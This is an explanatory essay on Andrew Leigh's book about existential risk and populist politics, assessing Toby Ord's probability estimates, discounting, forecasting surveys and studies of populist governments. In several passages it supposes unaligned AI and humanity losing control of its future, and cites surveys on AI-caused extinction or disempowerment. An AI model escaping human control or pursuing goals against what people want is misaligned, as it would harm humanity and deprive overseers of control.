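# Andrew Leigh's "What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics"

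## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics* (2021) is a short book by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh about dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Leigh writes about pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and argues that populist politics makes disaster more likely. He uses "populism" to mean politics, on the left or the right, that claims to speak for a pure people against a corrupt elite.

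Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The precipice* (2020) as any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Leigh takes his probabilities from Ord, but often speaks as if existential catastrophe and extinction were the same.

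Leigh practised law and took a doctorate in public policy at Harvard before working as a professor of economics at the Australian National University from 2004 to 2010, when he entered the federal parliament for the Labor Party. He wrote the book while Labor was in opposition and he was its shadow assistant minister for Treasury and charities. In his review, *Welcome to the Titanic*, the political scientist Paul ’t Hart (2021), a former colleague of Leigh's, counted eight books by Leigh since his election. Leigh has been an assistant minister since Labor won office in 2022.

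Leigh came to existential risk late. In the Lowy Institute's *What’s the worst that could happen?*, an article that shares the book's title, he recalls going to anti-nuclear rallies as a teenager and campaigning on climate change as an adult. Yet when he entered parliament, he cared about "people's quality of life, not the end of life itself". He told Sean Carroll, the physicist who hosts the podcast *Mindscape*, that artificial intelligence was not then on his list of worries. Thinking in probabilities changed his focus, and above all Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. The economist Joshua Gans, who had written a fairly optimistic book on innovation with Leigh in 2019, recalls in *How bad can it all be* that Leigh used the hours that the Covid-19 lockdown freed from meetings to "go somewhat darker".

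MIT Press published "What's the Worst That Could Happen?" in hardback in November 2021. It reached Australian shops that December, and a paperback followed in November 2024. The hardback has 234 pages, including more than sixty of references and index. Leigh makes the moral case in "Why the future matters" and then gives a chapter to each of his four main dangers: "Bad bugs" on pandemics and bioterrorism, "A second Venus" on climate change, "First we got the bomb" on nuclear war and "The last invention" on AI. "What are the odds?" compares their probabilities. Leigh turns to politics in "The populist risk", "The death of democracy" and "Fixing politics", and the last chapter is "The end".

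### The argument in steps

Leigh spreads his argument over the whole book, but it comes down to five claims:

1. If humanity survives, the number of people still to be born could be enormous.
2. Those people matter as much as people alive now.
3. Several dangers, the largest of them of human making, could cut that future off.
4. Politics gives those dangers much less attention than they deserve.
5. Populism deepens the neglect, so anyone who cares about survival should want to stem it.

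For the first claim, Leigh estimates that Earth has about another billion years. He told the Lowy Institute's readers that this is enough time for 30 million more generations, compared with roughly 10,000 so far. Elsewhere he speaks of trillions of future lives, which understates his own figures, since 30 million generations of four billion people each would be 120,000 trillion people. The exact number matters little, because his argument only requires that the people at stake in a catastrophe vastly outnumber the people it would kill.

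The first two claims together lead to longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live far in the future is a leading moral priority. Many readers will hesitate, because someone who is never born does not obviously lose anything. Leigh addresses this worry in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture he gave at the University of Tasmania, using a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so extinction is terrible for the living but no loss to the unborn. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total, so extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. Leigh grants that the total view has difficulties of its own, but he leans towards it because he finds it hard to believe that additional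 good lives have no value at all. That seems right to many people, but it implies only that those lives have some value, whereas the second claim is that they count in full.

On the fourth claim, the economist Christopher Coyne, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, reports Leigh as saying that private individuals underestimate the odds and scale of extreme events, especially distant ones. Governments must make up for this because they "control the military, levy taxes, and provide public goods". But politicians answer to today's voters, who have more immediate complaints.

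Leigh acknowledges that asteroids are an exception to the neglect of existential risks. He told Carroll that the 1998 films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* helped push the United States into tracking objects near Earth, with support from both parties. The remoteness of a danger therefore cannot fully explain its neglect. Hollywood has also made plenty of films about plagues, nuclear war and murderous machines, without a comparable effect. Tracking asteroids is not a partisan issue, whereas climate policy and disarmament divide people along existing lines, which fits Leigh's suspicion that the trouble lies in how politics is conducted. In an interview reported by Global Geneva, he compared populism to a bar fight, during which nobody is thinking about a retirement fund.

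### Columbus and the discount rate

Economists are likely to resist the second claim because it conflicts with discounting, one of their standard tools. Discounting treats a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today, by a set percentage for each year of delay. At a rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years has a present value of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its full amount. The effect is moderate over a decade or two but overwhelming over centuries.

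Leigh argues that if we discount human lives at 5 per cent a year, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. The arithmetic is correct, since Columbus lived about 500 years ago and 1.05 to the power 500 is about 39 billion, nearly five times the number of people now alive. By the same reasoning, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years' time. The result depends on the rate. At 3 per cent, one life in Columbus's day equals about 2.6 million today, which is still hard to defend but means he no longer outweighs everyone alive. Leigh calls favouring present lives over future ones "presentism", a word he takes from the philosopher William MacAskill, and regards it as a prejudice on a par with racism and sexism.

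Economists have good reasons to discount future money. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and money set aside today can earn a return. Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 10* considers a threatened loss of $4 quadrillion two centuries from now. At a discount rate of 7.5 per cent a year, preventing it is worth only about $2 billion today, or 35 cents for each of six billion people. The reasoning is that the same sum, if invested, would grow to more than the loss. The post also questions whether any investment would compound at that rate for 200 years.

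Leigh said in the Australian Treasury lecture that discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent make sense for comparing streams of income or consumption. He rejects applying them to whether people live at all. The investment argument for discounting does not apply there, because nobody can invest a life now and get several back later.

One can still defend some degree of pure time preference, which means caring more about people's welfare the closer they are in time, whatever their incomes. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* defends it as justified partiality between generations. Leigh himself appealed to partiality when Carroll asked for a reason that did not rest on adding up utility. He answered that people who love their children will love their grandchildren, and have no reason to stop at descendants they will never meet. But such affection usually fades with distance, and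 if it is acceptable for it to fade, people in the very remote future end up with little weight.

A more awkward objection for Leigh is that future people may never exist. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on longtermism, explains that one may discount their lives for that chance without thinking them any less valuable. Suppose the risk stays at one in six every century. Humanity then has about a 40 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, so a life at that distance counts for 40 per cent of a life today. That is far more than one part in 39 billion, so the Columbus example still holds. But the 30 million generations become unrealistic, because humanity could expect to last only another five or six centuries on average. The vast future in Leigh's first claim is realistic only if the risk falls a long way and stays low, so a longtermist has to hope for more than getting through one century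 by luck.

### Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war

Among disease risks, Leigh worries most about deliberate release. He told Carroll that natural viruses tend to be either very contagious or very deadly, but an engineered one could be both. His main example is a team at the University of Alberta that rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work took about six months and $100,000. The journal *Science* declined to publish it, but another journal did. Past attackers were less capable. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo failed to turn a disease into a weapon and used the nerve agent sarin instead. Leigh wants companies and machines that synthesise DNA to check each order against known dangerous sequences, and he wants limits on publishing research that makes pathogens worse. He also wants a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, whose monitoring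 budget he says is smaller than that of a McDonald's restaurant. He would spend more on spotting outbreaks early. ProMED, a network through which doctors share reports of unusual illness, had a budget of about $1 million a year. These measures would be worth having against ordinary epidemics too, so the case for them does not depend heavily on the extreme scenario.

Leigh hesitated to include climate change until the late Harvard economist Martin Weitzman persuaded him, with rough odds of one in ten for 6°C of warming and one in a hundred for 10°C. The chapter title refers to Venus, where a runaway greenhouse effect boiled away the water. When Carroll pressed him on the comparison, Leigh agreed that the same outcome on Earth was very unlikely and that Venus took something like 10 million years to dry out. The nearer danger is that feedback, such as melting ice sheets, drives temperatures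 well past the central forecasts. He describes famine, violence and flooded coastal cities, which would be a calamity but would count as existential only if humanity could never recover. The familiar remedies are renewable energy, subsidies for clean technology, an end to polluting plants, and help for poorer countries to develop more cleanly. Global Geneva reports that Leigh also argues that even modest cuts in emissions now can greatly reduce the chance of the worst outcomes.

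Leigh fears the accidental use of nuclear weapons as much as their deliberate use. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine crew thought they were under attack from American depth charges and came close to firing a nuclear weapon. Leigh calls every warhead a potential point of failure, and each new nuclear state adds to the number of people who could launch one. Whether a nuclear war would threaten the species depends largely on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight and harvests collapse. He concedes that nobody has a good estimate of how likely a war is, or how likely it would be to go that far. He proposes taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, cutting stockpiles, fitting missiles with a means of recall, and having every nuclear state promise not to strike first. In Australian Book Review's *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction*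 (2022), former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans found Leigh's remedies for the various dangers "hardly original" but worth repeating while publics remain disengaged and governments slow.

The AI chapter follows the same plan, with a danger and then a list of remedies.

### Insurance and Stoicism

Leigh argues that we should act to prevent catastrophes even if they are unlikely. He told The Canberra Times that households insure against fire because a fire would ruin them, even though most houses never burn down. Few people bother to insure a mobile phone. He complains that most political effort goes to problems comparable to losing a phone.

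The insurance comparison is a good argument for spending something on unlikely disasters, but it is less helpful on how much to spend. An insurer sets the premium on a house from long records of fires, and there is no such record for the end of civilisation. Nor could a payout compensate anyone afterwards, so Leigh is recommending something closer to a smoke alarm than to an insurance policy. The comparison also leaves out a political problem with prevention, which is that success can make it look unnecessary. ’t Hart recalls that governments spent heavily on the Y2K computer bug before 2000. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted, although some of those involved credited the precautions.

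Leigh ends the book by offering the four cardinal virtues of Stoicism, an ancient school of philosophy, as the answer to populist anger. He lists them as courage, prudence, justice and moderation, and gives Nelson Mandela as a modern example. For a working politician, this means avoiding needless personal attacks, because heated arguments seldom help those who care about the long term.

Gans objected that some of these dangers surely call for a degree of panic, and that Stoicism looks like the opposite. The objection is only partly fair, because Leigh is mostly asking for civility, and a person can be alarmed about a virus and still be civil to the opposition. When Carroll asked how a whole society might become wiser and more Stoic, Leigh said he was not sure he had a good strategy. He described Stoicism as a personal project for any politician who wants to reduce catastrophic risk.

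## Where do the probabilities come from, and does the book use them correctly?

Leigh takes his probabilities from a table in *The Precipice* instead of estimating them himself. The table lists Ord's best guess at the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) | 1 in 10 |
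| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human making, such as dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
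| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The figures for natural dangers rest on fairly good evidence. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says that our species has lived through about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed even a 1 per cent risk per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far smaller. Astronomers have also found most of the large asteroids that come near Earth and plotted their paths.

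Nobody has a record like that for engineered pandemics or superhuman AI, the dangers to which Ord assigns his largest probabilities. He reached his figure for AI by multiplying two judgements: a chance of about 50 per cent that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that we would then lose control of our future.

Ord described the whole table as his "own subjective estimates". He published it because a word like "serious" does not tell readers whether he means one in a million or one in ten, and he did not expect his arguments to compel anyone to accept the exact figures. He added that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found that margin surprisingly narrow and suspected that the figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The AI estimate,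 at one in ten, could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low. MichaelA was also unsure whether Ord's category of unaligned AI covers only systems that seize power for themselves or also systems that faithfully serve a tyrant.

Specialists disagree about the other large entries too. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites both Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics and the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, though possible.

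When Carroll asked where the one in six figure came from, Leigh acknowledged that the numbers were "heavily back of the envelope", with huge margins of error, and said that he wanted only a rough order of magnitude.

### From the parts to one in six

Evans, in his review for Australian Book Review, called the individual figures "knowledgeable guesstimates" and complained that neither Leigh nor Ord properly explains how they combine into one in six. The arithmetic is short. Simply adding up the table gives 19 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts futures with two catastrophes twice. It is better to multiply the chances of escaping each danger and subtract the result from one:

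1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999) ≈ 0.18

The numbers in the bracket are the chances of escaping the first seven dangers in the table. The other four are too unlikely to change the result much. The calculation comes out a little above Ord's total of one in six (16.7 per cent).

The calculation assumes that the dangers are independent, which they probably are not. People who mishandle one powerful technology are more likely to mishandle another. That would concentrate the catastrophes in fewer possible futures, leaving more futures with none and lowering the total risk. Ord also rounded his figures heavily, so the gap between 18 and 17 per cent means very little.

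Evans may have been puzzled because he took one in six to be the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, the four dangers Leigh gives chapters to. Those four add up to only about 13 per cent. Nearly all the rest comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which Leigh's readers could easily overlook.

The one-in-six total also depends mostly on one philosopher's judgement, Ord's estimate of the risk from AI. Without AI, the combined risk falls to about 9 per cent. If the AI risk is three times Ord's figure, the total rises to 36 per cent, and if it is a third of his figure, the total falls to 12 per cent. Tripling the risk from nuclear war adds less than a fifth of a percentage point.

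Ord's total already allows for people recognizing the dangers and acting on them. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate is about one in three if humanity mostly keeps ignoring them. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which we will probably remove. Leigh complains that politicians neglect these risks, so the higher figure would have suited his argument better.

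Leigh told Carroll that he would add widespread authoritarianism to the list of dangers, ranking it higher than Ord does, but he still gave the total as about one in six. That is defensible as a rough figure, since Ord already counts dystopia among the "other" dangers, but it confirms that Leigh did not recalculate anything.

### Car crashes and murders

MIT Press uses the estimate to sell the book. According to its blurb, a typical US resident has a one-in-six chance of dying in a catastrophe, making such a death 15 times more likely than dying in a car crash and 31 times more likely than being murdered. The blurb doesn't mention that the one-in-six estimate covers a century.

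The comparison can be reconstructed by spreading a one-in-six risk evenly over 100 years. This gives an annual risk of one in 600, or 0.17 per cent, which is equivalent to 167 deaths a year per 100,000 people. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024, or about 11.5 per 100,000 people, so the risk is 14.5 times as high. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives a provisional 36,640 deaths, or about 10.7 per 100,000, which raises the multiple to nearly 16. For murder, the multiple of 31 implies a rate of 5.4 per 100,000, close to the American rate in the late 2010s.

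So the calculations are right for the United States if one accepts Ord's figure, but not for other countries. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, of which Leigh is a fellow, repeated the "fifteen times" figure for the typical Australian. Australia has fewer than half as many road deaths per head as the United States, so the multiple there should be more than 30.

The ratio changes little if a century's risk is compared with a lifetime's risk of a crash instead of a single year's. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*, put an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash at one in 120, which assumes a life of about 78 years. Over those 78 years, Ord's estimate implies a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe, about 16 times the chance of dying in a crash.

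Geier was reporting an earlier version of the same comparison. In 2016 a group called the Global Priorities Project announced that an extinction event was over five times more likely than a car crash to kill a typical person. The risk consultant Peter Sandman explains the error in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The group had taken a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. Its author, Nicholas Stern, had only assumed that number for a model, and the group published a correction. Leigh's comparison has a better basis, because Ord was trying to estimate the risk. But readers still can't check the chance of catastrophe against official records, as they can with road deaths.

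The comparison also treats Ord's total as a chance of dying, although many people could live through a collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment it becomes unavoidable, which for climate change could be long before most of its victims die. Coyne also blurred the difference between catastrophe and death when he called one in six the odds of "human extinction" in his review for the Independent Institute, and Leigh used the figure for the complete loss of the species in his 2026 Australian Treasury lecture.

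Even if only half of Ord's total consisted of events that kill everyone, those events would still be about seven times as likely to kill an American as a car crash. The comparison also errs in the other direction, because a disaster can kill billions without being existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, although other modellers expect a milder effect on the climate. Ord's figures leave out any such war from which humanity would eventually recover, even though its victims would have died in a catastrophe. Nobody knows which error is larger, so "fifteen times" is too precise, though it is still reasonable to say "likelier than a car crash".

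### The trouble with a yearly average

Dividing a century's risk by 100 implies that every year is equally dangerous. One reviewer of the book objected that this is plainly false for AI. The yearly average implies that AI had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity in 2021. The reviewer thought the real risk that year was much lower and expected it to climb steeply in later years, until people either control the technology or succumb to it.

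Ord agrees about the timing. He told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he did not think a catastrophe from AI or engineered pandemics could really happen the next year, though either could well happen within a hundred years. This is quite damaging to the car-crash claim if the claim is about the year the book came out. Without AI, engineered pandemics, and the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, most of which also concern future technology, the remaining risks are nuclear war, environmental damage including climate change, and natural dangers. Together they come to about 0.3 per cent a century, or roughly 3 deaths a year per 100,000 people, which is lower than the risk of dying in a car crash or being murdered. The claim is much stronger for a child, who will be alive when the newer dangers mature, than for a reader of 80.

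The same reviewer used annualised risks to work out how many deaths each danger causes on average. A one-in-ten chance of killing 8 billion people, spread over 100 years, gives 8 million expected deaths a year from unaligned AI. Engineered pandemics account for 2.7 million, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage for 80,000 each. Floods, earthquakes, storms and other natural disasters kill about 60,000 people a year. The reviewer wanted to show that governments have reason to act even if they care only about people alive today. That is a good reason, but the 8 million figure has the same two faults as the car-crash comparison, since it assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone and that the risk is the same every year. It is also an average that no single year will match, because nearly every year will have no such deaths and one might have billions.

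The reviewer also thought that Leigh had devoted his chapters to the wrong dangers. Ord puts the risk from environmental damage other than climate change at one in 1,000, the same as nuclear war, yet Leigh covers it only briefly. Ord's estimates for "unforeseen" and "other" dangers are even higher, at 33 and 20 times the risk of nuclear war.

Leigh has a reasonable defence. Governments know how to take missiles off alert, but it is hard to write a chapter of remedies for dangers nobody has foreseen. Ord's figure for environmental damage is also among his more doubtful ones. MichaelA suspected it was too high, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a direct path from pollution or depleted resources to full extinction implausible. Nuclear war deserves a chapter even if humanity would survive it, because it would still be among the worst events in history.

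### Where the estimates stand now

Ord returned to his figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers and said that none had "moved that far". He thought the climate risk had fallen, because emissions were running well below the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw no clear rise or fall in the risks from pandemics or AI. Vaccine makers had become much faster, for example, but AI could help more people to engineer a disease. AI systems had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, but the largest technology companies were now racing to build them.

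The largest survey of AI researchers, which Leigh summarised in the Australian Treasury lecture, produced figures near Ord's. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They worded the question in three ways. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, and between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance above 10 per cent. Grace's team published the results in 2025 but collected the answers in autumn 2023, so they predate much of the recent progress in AI.

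Forecasters have given much lower estimates than Ord. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-term prediction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI alone, the medians were 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Extinction is narrower than Ord's existential catastrophe, which explains some of the gap, but it is the right measure for a claim about dying. An American is about seven times as likely to die in an extinction as in a car crash if the experts' 6 per cent is right, and about equally likely if the superforecasters' 1 per cent is.

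The tournament's short-term results don't show whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters more. The institute checked 38 of the short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that the two groups had done about equally well. Even if one group had done better, skill at three-year questions may tell us little about skill at forecasting to the end of the century.

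The newest figures are higher, though they come from people one would expect to be worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) was 2033. Ord had given only a 50 per cent chance of AI more intelligent than humanity in the whole century. Someone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain, and accepts Ord's one-in-five chance of losing control of it, would put the AI risk alone at nearly 20 per cent.

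In May and June 2026, a less selective panel answered a question about a milder outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Such an event would be on the scale of a plane crash or a major hurricane, so these percentages are not comparable with Ord's one in ten.

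## Does populism make catastrophe more likely, and would Leigh's remedies help?

Leigh thinks that dealing with a long-term threat takes strong science, effective institutions, engagement with the rest of the world, and a sense of cooperation and order. He considers populists hostile to all four, calling them "anti-intellectual, anti-institutional, anti-international, and anti-irenic", where "irenic" means striving for peace and consensus. Evans, reviewing the book for Australian Book Review, quotes his line that we should no more expect populists to lead well in a crisis than expect jockeys to be good at basketball.

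In his review for the Independent Institute, Coyne explains how each attitude is supposed to raise the danger. Leaders who regard experts as part of the elite tend to ignore their warnings. Attacks on government agencies and the media make policy worse and leave the public less informed. Suspicion of foreigners and international bodies hinders agreements between countries and can create tensions that lead to war. A politician who gains from division has little reason to talk about a danger everybody shares. Leigh's examples include Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and Jair Bolsonaro's record on climate change in Brazil.

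Leigh sorts American politicians by whether they put equality or liberty first, and by whether they are internationalists or populists:

| | Left (equality) | Right (liberty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Internationalist** | Barack Obama, Joe Biden | Mitt Romney, George Bush |
| **Populist** | Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Donald Trump, Sarah Palin |

This grid makes internationalism the opposite of populism, which is questionable. A politician can set a pure people against a corrupt elite without being hostile to other countries. If Leigh treats populists as anti-international by definition, he cannot also claim to have found that they are bad at international cooperation. The grid also puts Sanders, who has long campaigned for deep cuts in emissions, in the same row as Trump, who dismisses climate science.

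### Where populists come from, and where they might lead

Leigh gives five causes for the recent rise of populism, which he calls jobs, snobs, race, pace and luck. Work has become less secure. Party elites have failed to take populists seriously. Politicians have played on fear of people who are different. Technology and culture have changed disorientingly fast. And some elections were so close that they could easily have gone the other way.

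There is good evidence that economic trouble helps populists gain power. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, estimate that a banking crisis raises the probability of a populist coming to power by more than 40 percentage points.

Populists could also destroy democracy. Leigh describes how Adolf Hitler, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines came to power through democratic processes and then dismantled them. He thinks elected leaders in Hungary and Turkey have also attacked their countries' institutions, often in steps too small to notice.

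Leigh ranks totalitarianism higher than Ord does partly for this reason and partly because of technology. He told Carroll he was thinking of authoritarianism enabled by surveillance, and he wants export controls on tools such as facial recognition. A government that can watch everybody might stop any revolt before it starts, and so last longer than past tyrannies.

One reviewer objected that Leigh and Ord are not really talking about the same thing. Ord counts a tyranny only if it is permanent, so it would have to cover nearly the whole world. Leigh mostly describes terrible things happening to single countries. Populists also tend to be inward-looking nationalists, who seem unlikely to build a world government.

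But inward-looking leaders can still start wars. Hitler was a nationalist who tried to conquer a continent, and ’t Hart reports that Leigh expects entrenched populists to be aggressive abroad as well as repressive at home. War between great powers is a more plausible route from populism to existential catastrophe than a single worldwide tyranny.

Full dictatorship is also an unusual outcome. Funke and colleagues studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers and found that eight turned fully authoritarian, most of them decades ago. That is about 16 per cent, which is alarming for voters, but we would need the rate for other elected leaders to know how much of it is due to populism.

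### The economic record

Funke and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what populists do in office. They classified almost 1,500 leaders in 60 countries since 1900, using 770 books, chapters and articles. Their definition of a populist is close to Leigh's.

For each populist government, they then built an imaginary twin of the country. The twin was a weighted mix of countries without populist leaders, chosen so that its economy had followed nearly the same path as the real country's over the previous 15 years. For the first two or three years after the populist took office, the two economies performed about equally well. After 15 years, the real country's income per head was 10 per cent lower than the twin's. Its public debt was up to 10 percentage points of GDP higher, and inequality had not noticeably fallen.

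The results for institutions matter more to Leigh's argument than those for growth, because slower growth is not an existential risk. Within ten years, scores for judicial independence, fair elections and press freedom were 5 to 15 points lower than in the twin, roughly the difference between Norway and Colombia. Trade and financial links with other countries also declined. These findings support Leigh on institutions. They support him less directly on global engagement, because a country can raise tariffs and still sign arms treaties. Populists stayed in power for eight years on average, compared with four for other leaders, so the damage had time to build up.

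It is harder to say whether populism caused all this. Funke and colleagues admit that "no perfect strategy exists" for establishing this. Countries often turn to populists after a crisis, and a crisis can hold back an economy for years whoever is in charge. The twin is a fair comparison only if it shows what would have happened without the populist. The team got similar results when they left out Latin America and when they used other researchers' lists of populists.

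The size of the effect is uncertain. In *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"* (2024), Chuang, Holian and colleagues reproduced the team's simpler estimates, which compare growth rates directly without building twins. When they added the years 1915 to 1945, the estimated loss of growth over the 15 years after a populist took office shrank from 0.73 to 0.53 percentage points a year and was no longer statistically significant. Excluding the two world wars is defensible, but it also removes Hitler and Mussolini, the cases that would worry Leigh most.

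Newer research on Latin America has reached a similar conclusion to the original study. In *Lessons from Populism in Latin America*, which covers the past 55 years, Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner (2026) concluded that populist leaders weakened both institutions and economies. How long these leaders lasted depended on outside conditions, especially the prices of their countries' exports relative to imports. Voters may therefore be slow to punish bad policy while export prices are high.

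### Covid as a test

Covid-19 tests Leigh's thesis more directly than growth does because, though not an existential threat, it was an unfamiliar danger that called for science and cooperation. Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021) compared 42 countries during 2020 in *Populism and COVID-19*, about a dozen of them under populist governments. Excess mortality, meaning deaths above the level predicted from earlier years, averaged 18 per cent under populists and 8 per cent elsewhere. The gap was still about 8 percentage points after they allowed for differences between regions and between weeks of the year.

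Bayerlein and colleagues have weaker evidence for their explanation of the gap than for the gap itself. They argue that populists took less action and that their citizens were less careful. But populists scored higher than other governments on the standard index of government responses. The ranking reversed only after the researchers subtracted points for violations of democratic standards, on the grounds that some measures were meant to seize power. That worry is reasonable, but an abusive lockdown can still slow a virus. People also moved around about as much in both groups of countries. Populist countries looked worse only when the researchers multiplied movement by the share of Covid tests that came back positive, which partly builds the severity of the outbreak into the measure of behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that they found correlations and did not establish cause.

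Populists also differed widely from one another. Brett Meyer of the Tony Blair Institute found that only five of the 17 populist leaders in power at the start of 2020 played down the virus. They led Belarus, Brazil, Mexico, Nicaragua and the United States. Using data up to July 2021, he estimated that populist leaders were associated with just under 800 extra deaths a month, mostly because of those who had played it down. He found no overall difference in policy.

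Hungary, India, the Philippines, Poland and Turkey are the puzzling cases. Their leaders took the virus seriously, imposed stricter measures than other governments and used excessive emergency powers, yet their countries still had more cases and deaths. Meyer suggests some of these leaders relaxed restrictions too early or made exceptions for their supporters. India, for example, had a harsh early lockdown but later allowed the Kumbh Mela, a huge religious gathering.

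*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a much larger comparison covering 177 countries up to September 2021, found no clear effect of populism. The researchers tested 28 features of health care, government and society, including whether the head of government had run a populist campaign. Of the governance measures, only corruption had a significant link to infections, as the Niskanen Center notes. Trust between people mattered much more. If the link is causal, infections worldwide would have been about 40 per cent lower had people everywhere trusted one another at least as much as Danes do.

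This does not refute the earlier results. With 28 features to test, the researchers set a very strict standard for significance, and they looked at infections and the fatality rate among infected people rather than excess deaths. But the result suggests that populism was not among the main reasons some countries fared worse than others. Populists may do harm partly by lowering trust, although low trust probably also helps them get elected.

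### Do other governments do better?

Leigh's argument requires populists to do worse than other politicians, but other politicians have a poor record too. According to *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, Belgium had about 158 excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 2020, compared with 97 in Brazil under Bolsonaro. Belgium's older population explains some of the difference, but the country did not lack respect for experts or international institutions.

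On slow risks, Leigh's own examples count against mainstream governments. He told Carroll that only a handful of countries had climate policies consistent with 2°C of warming, and that even the European Union was only coming close. Governments of every kind have set tiny budgets for monitoring biological weapons and spotting outbreaks. Coyne adds that nuclear weapons exist only because governments built them, and most of the leaders responsible were not populists in Leigh's sense. Populists can also do well when a danger is immediate. Trump's first administration paid for Operation Warp Speed, which helped companies produce Covid vaccines within a year.

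Short-sightedness is a problem for democratic politics in general. Populism may well make it worse, particularly by weakening institutions, but most of the neglect of catastrophic risks would remain even if every populist left office.

### Trump and AI in 2026

American AI policy offers a more recent test. On 14 September 2026, Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and called fears of AI destroying the world a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared them to warnings about climate change and rejected international calls for guardrails. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". These statements illustrate Leigh's argument well, because Trump dismissed the experts,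 rejected international action and offered himself in place of an institution.

His actions fit the thesis less well. Later that month he signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies, and in November Reuters reported him as saying that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Voluntary commitments are much weaker than law, but someone who thought the danger was imaginary would be unlikely to sign them. Fear of falling behind China would also tempt any American president, populist or not, to go easy on AI companies.

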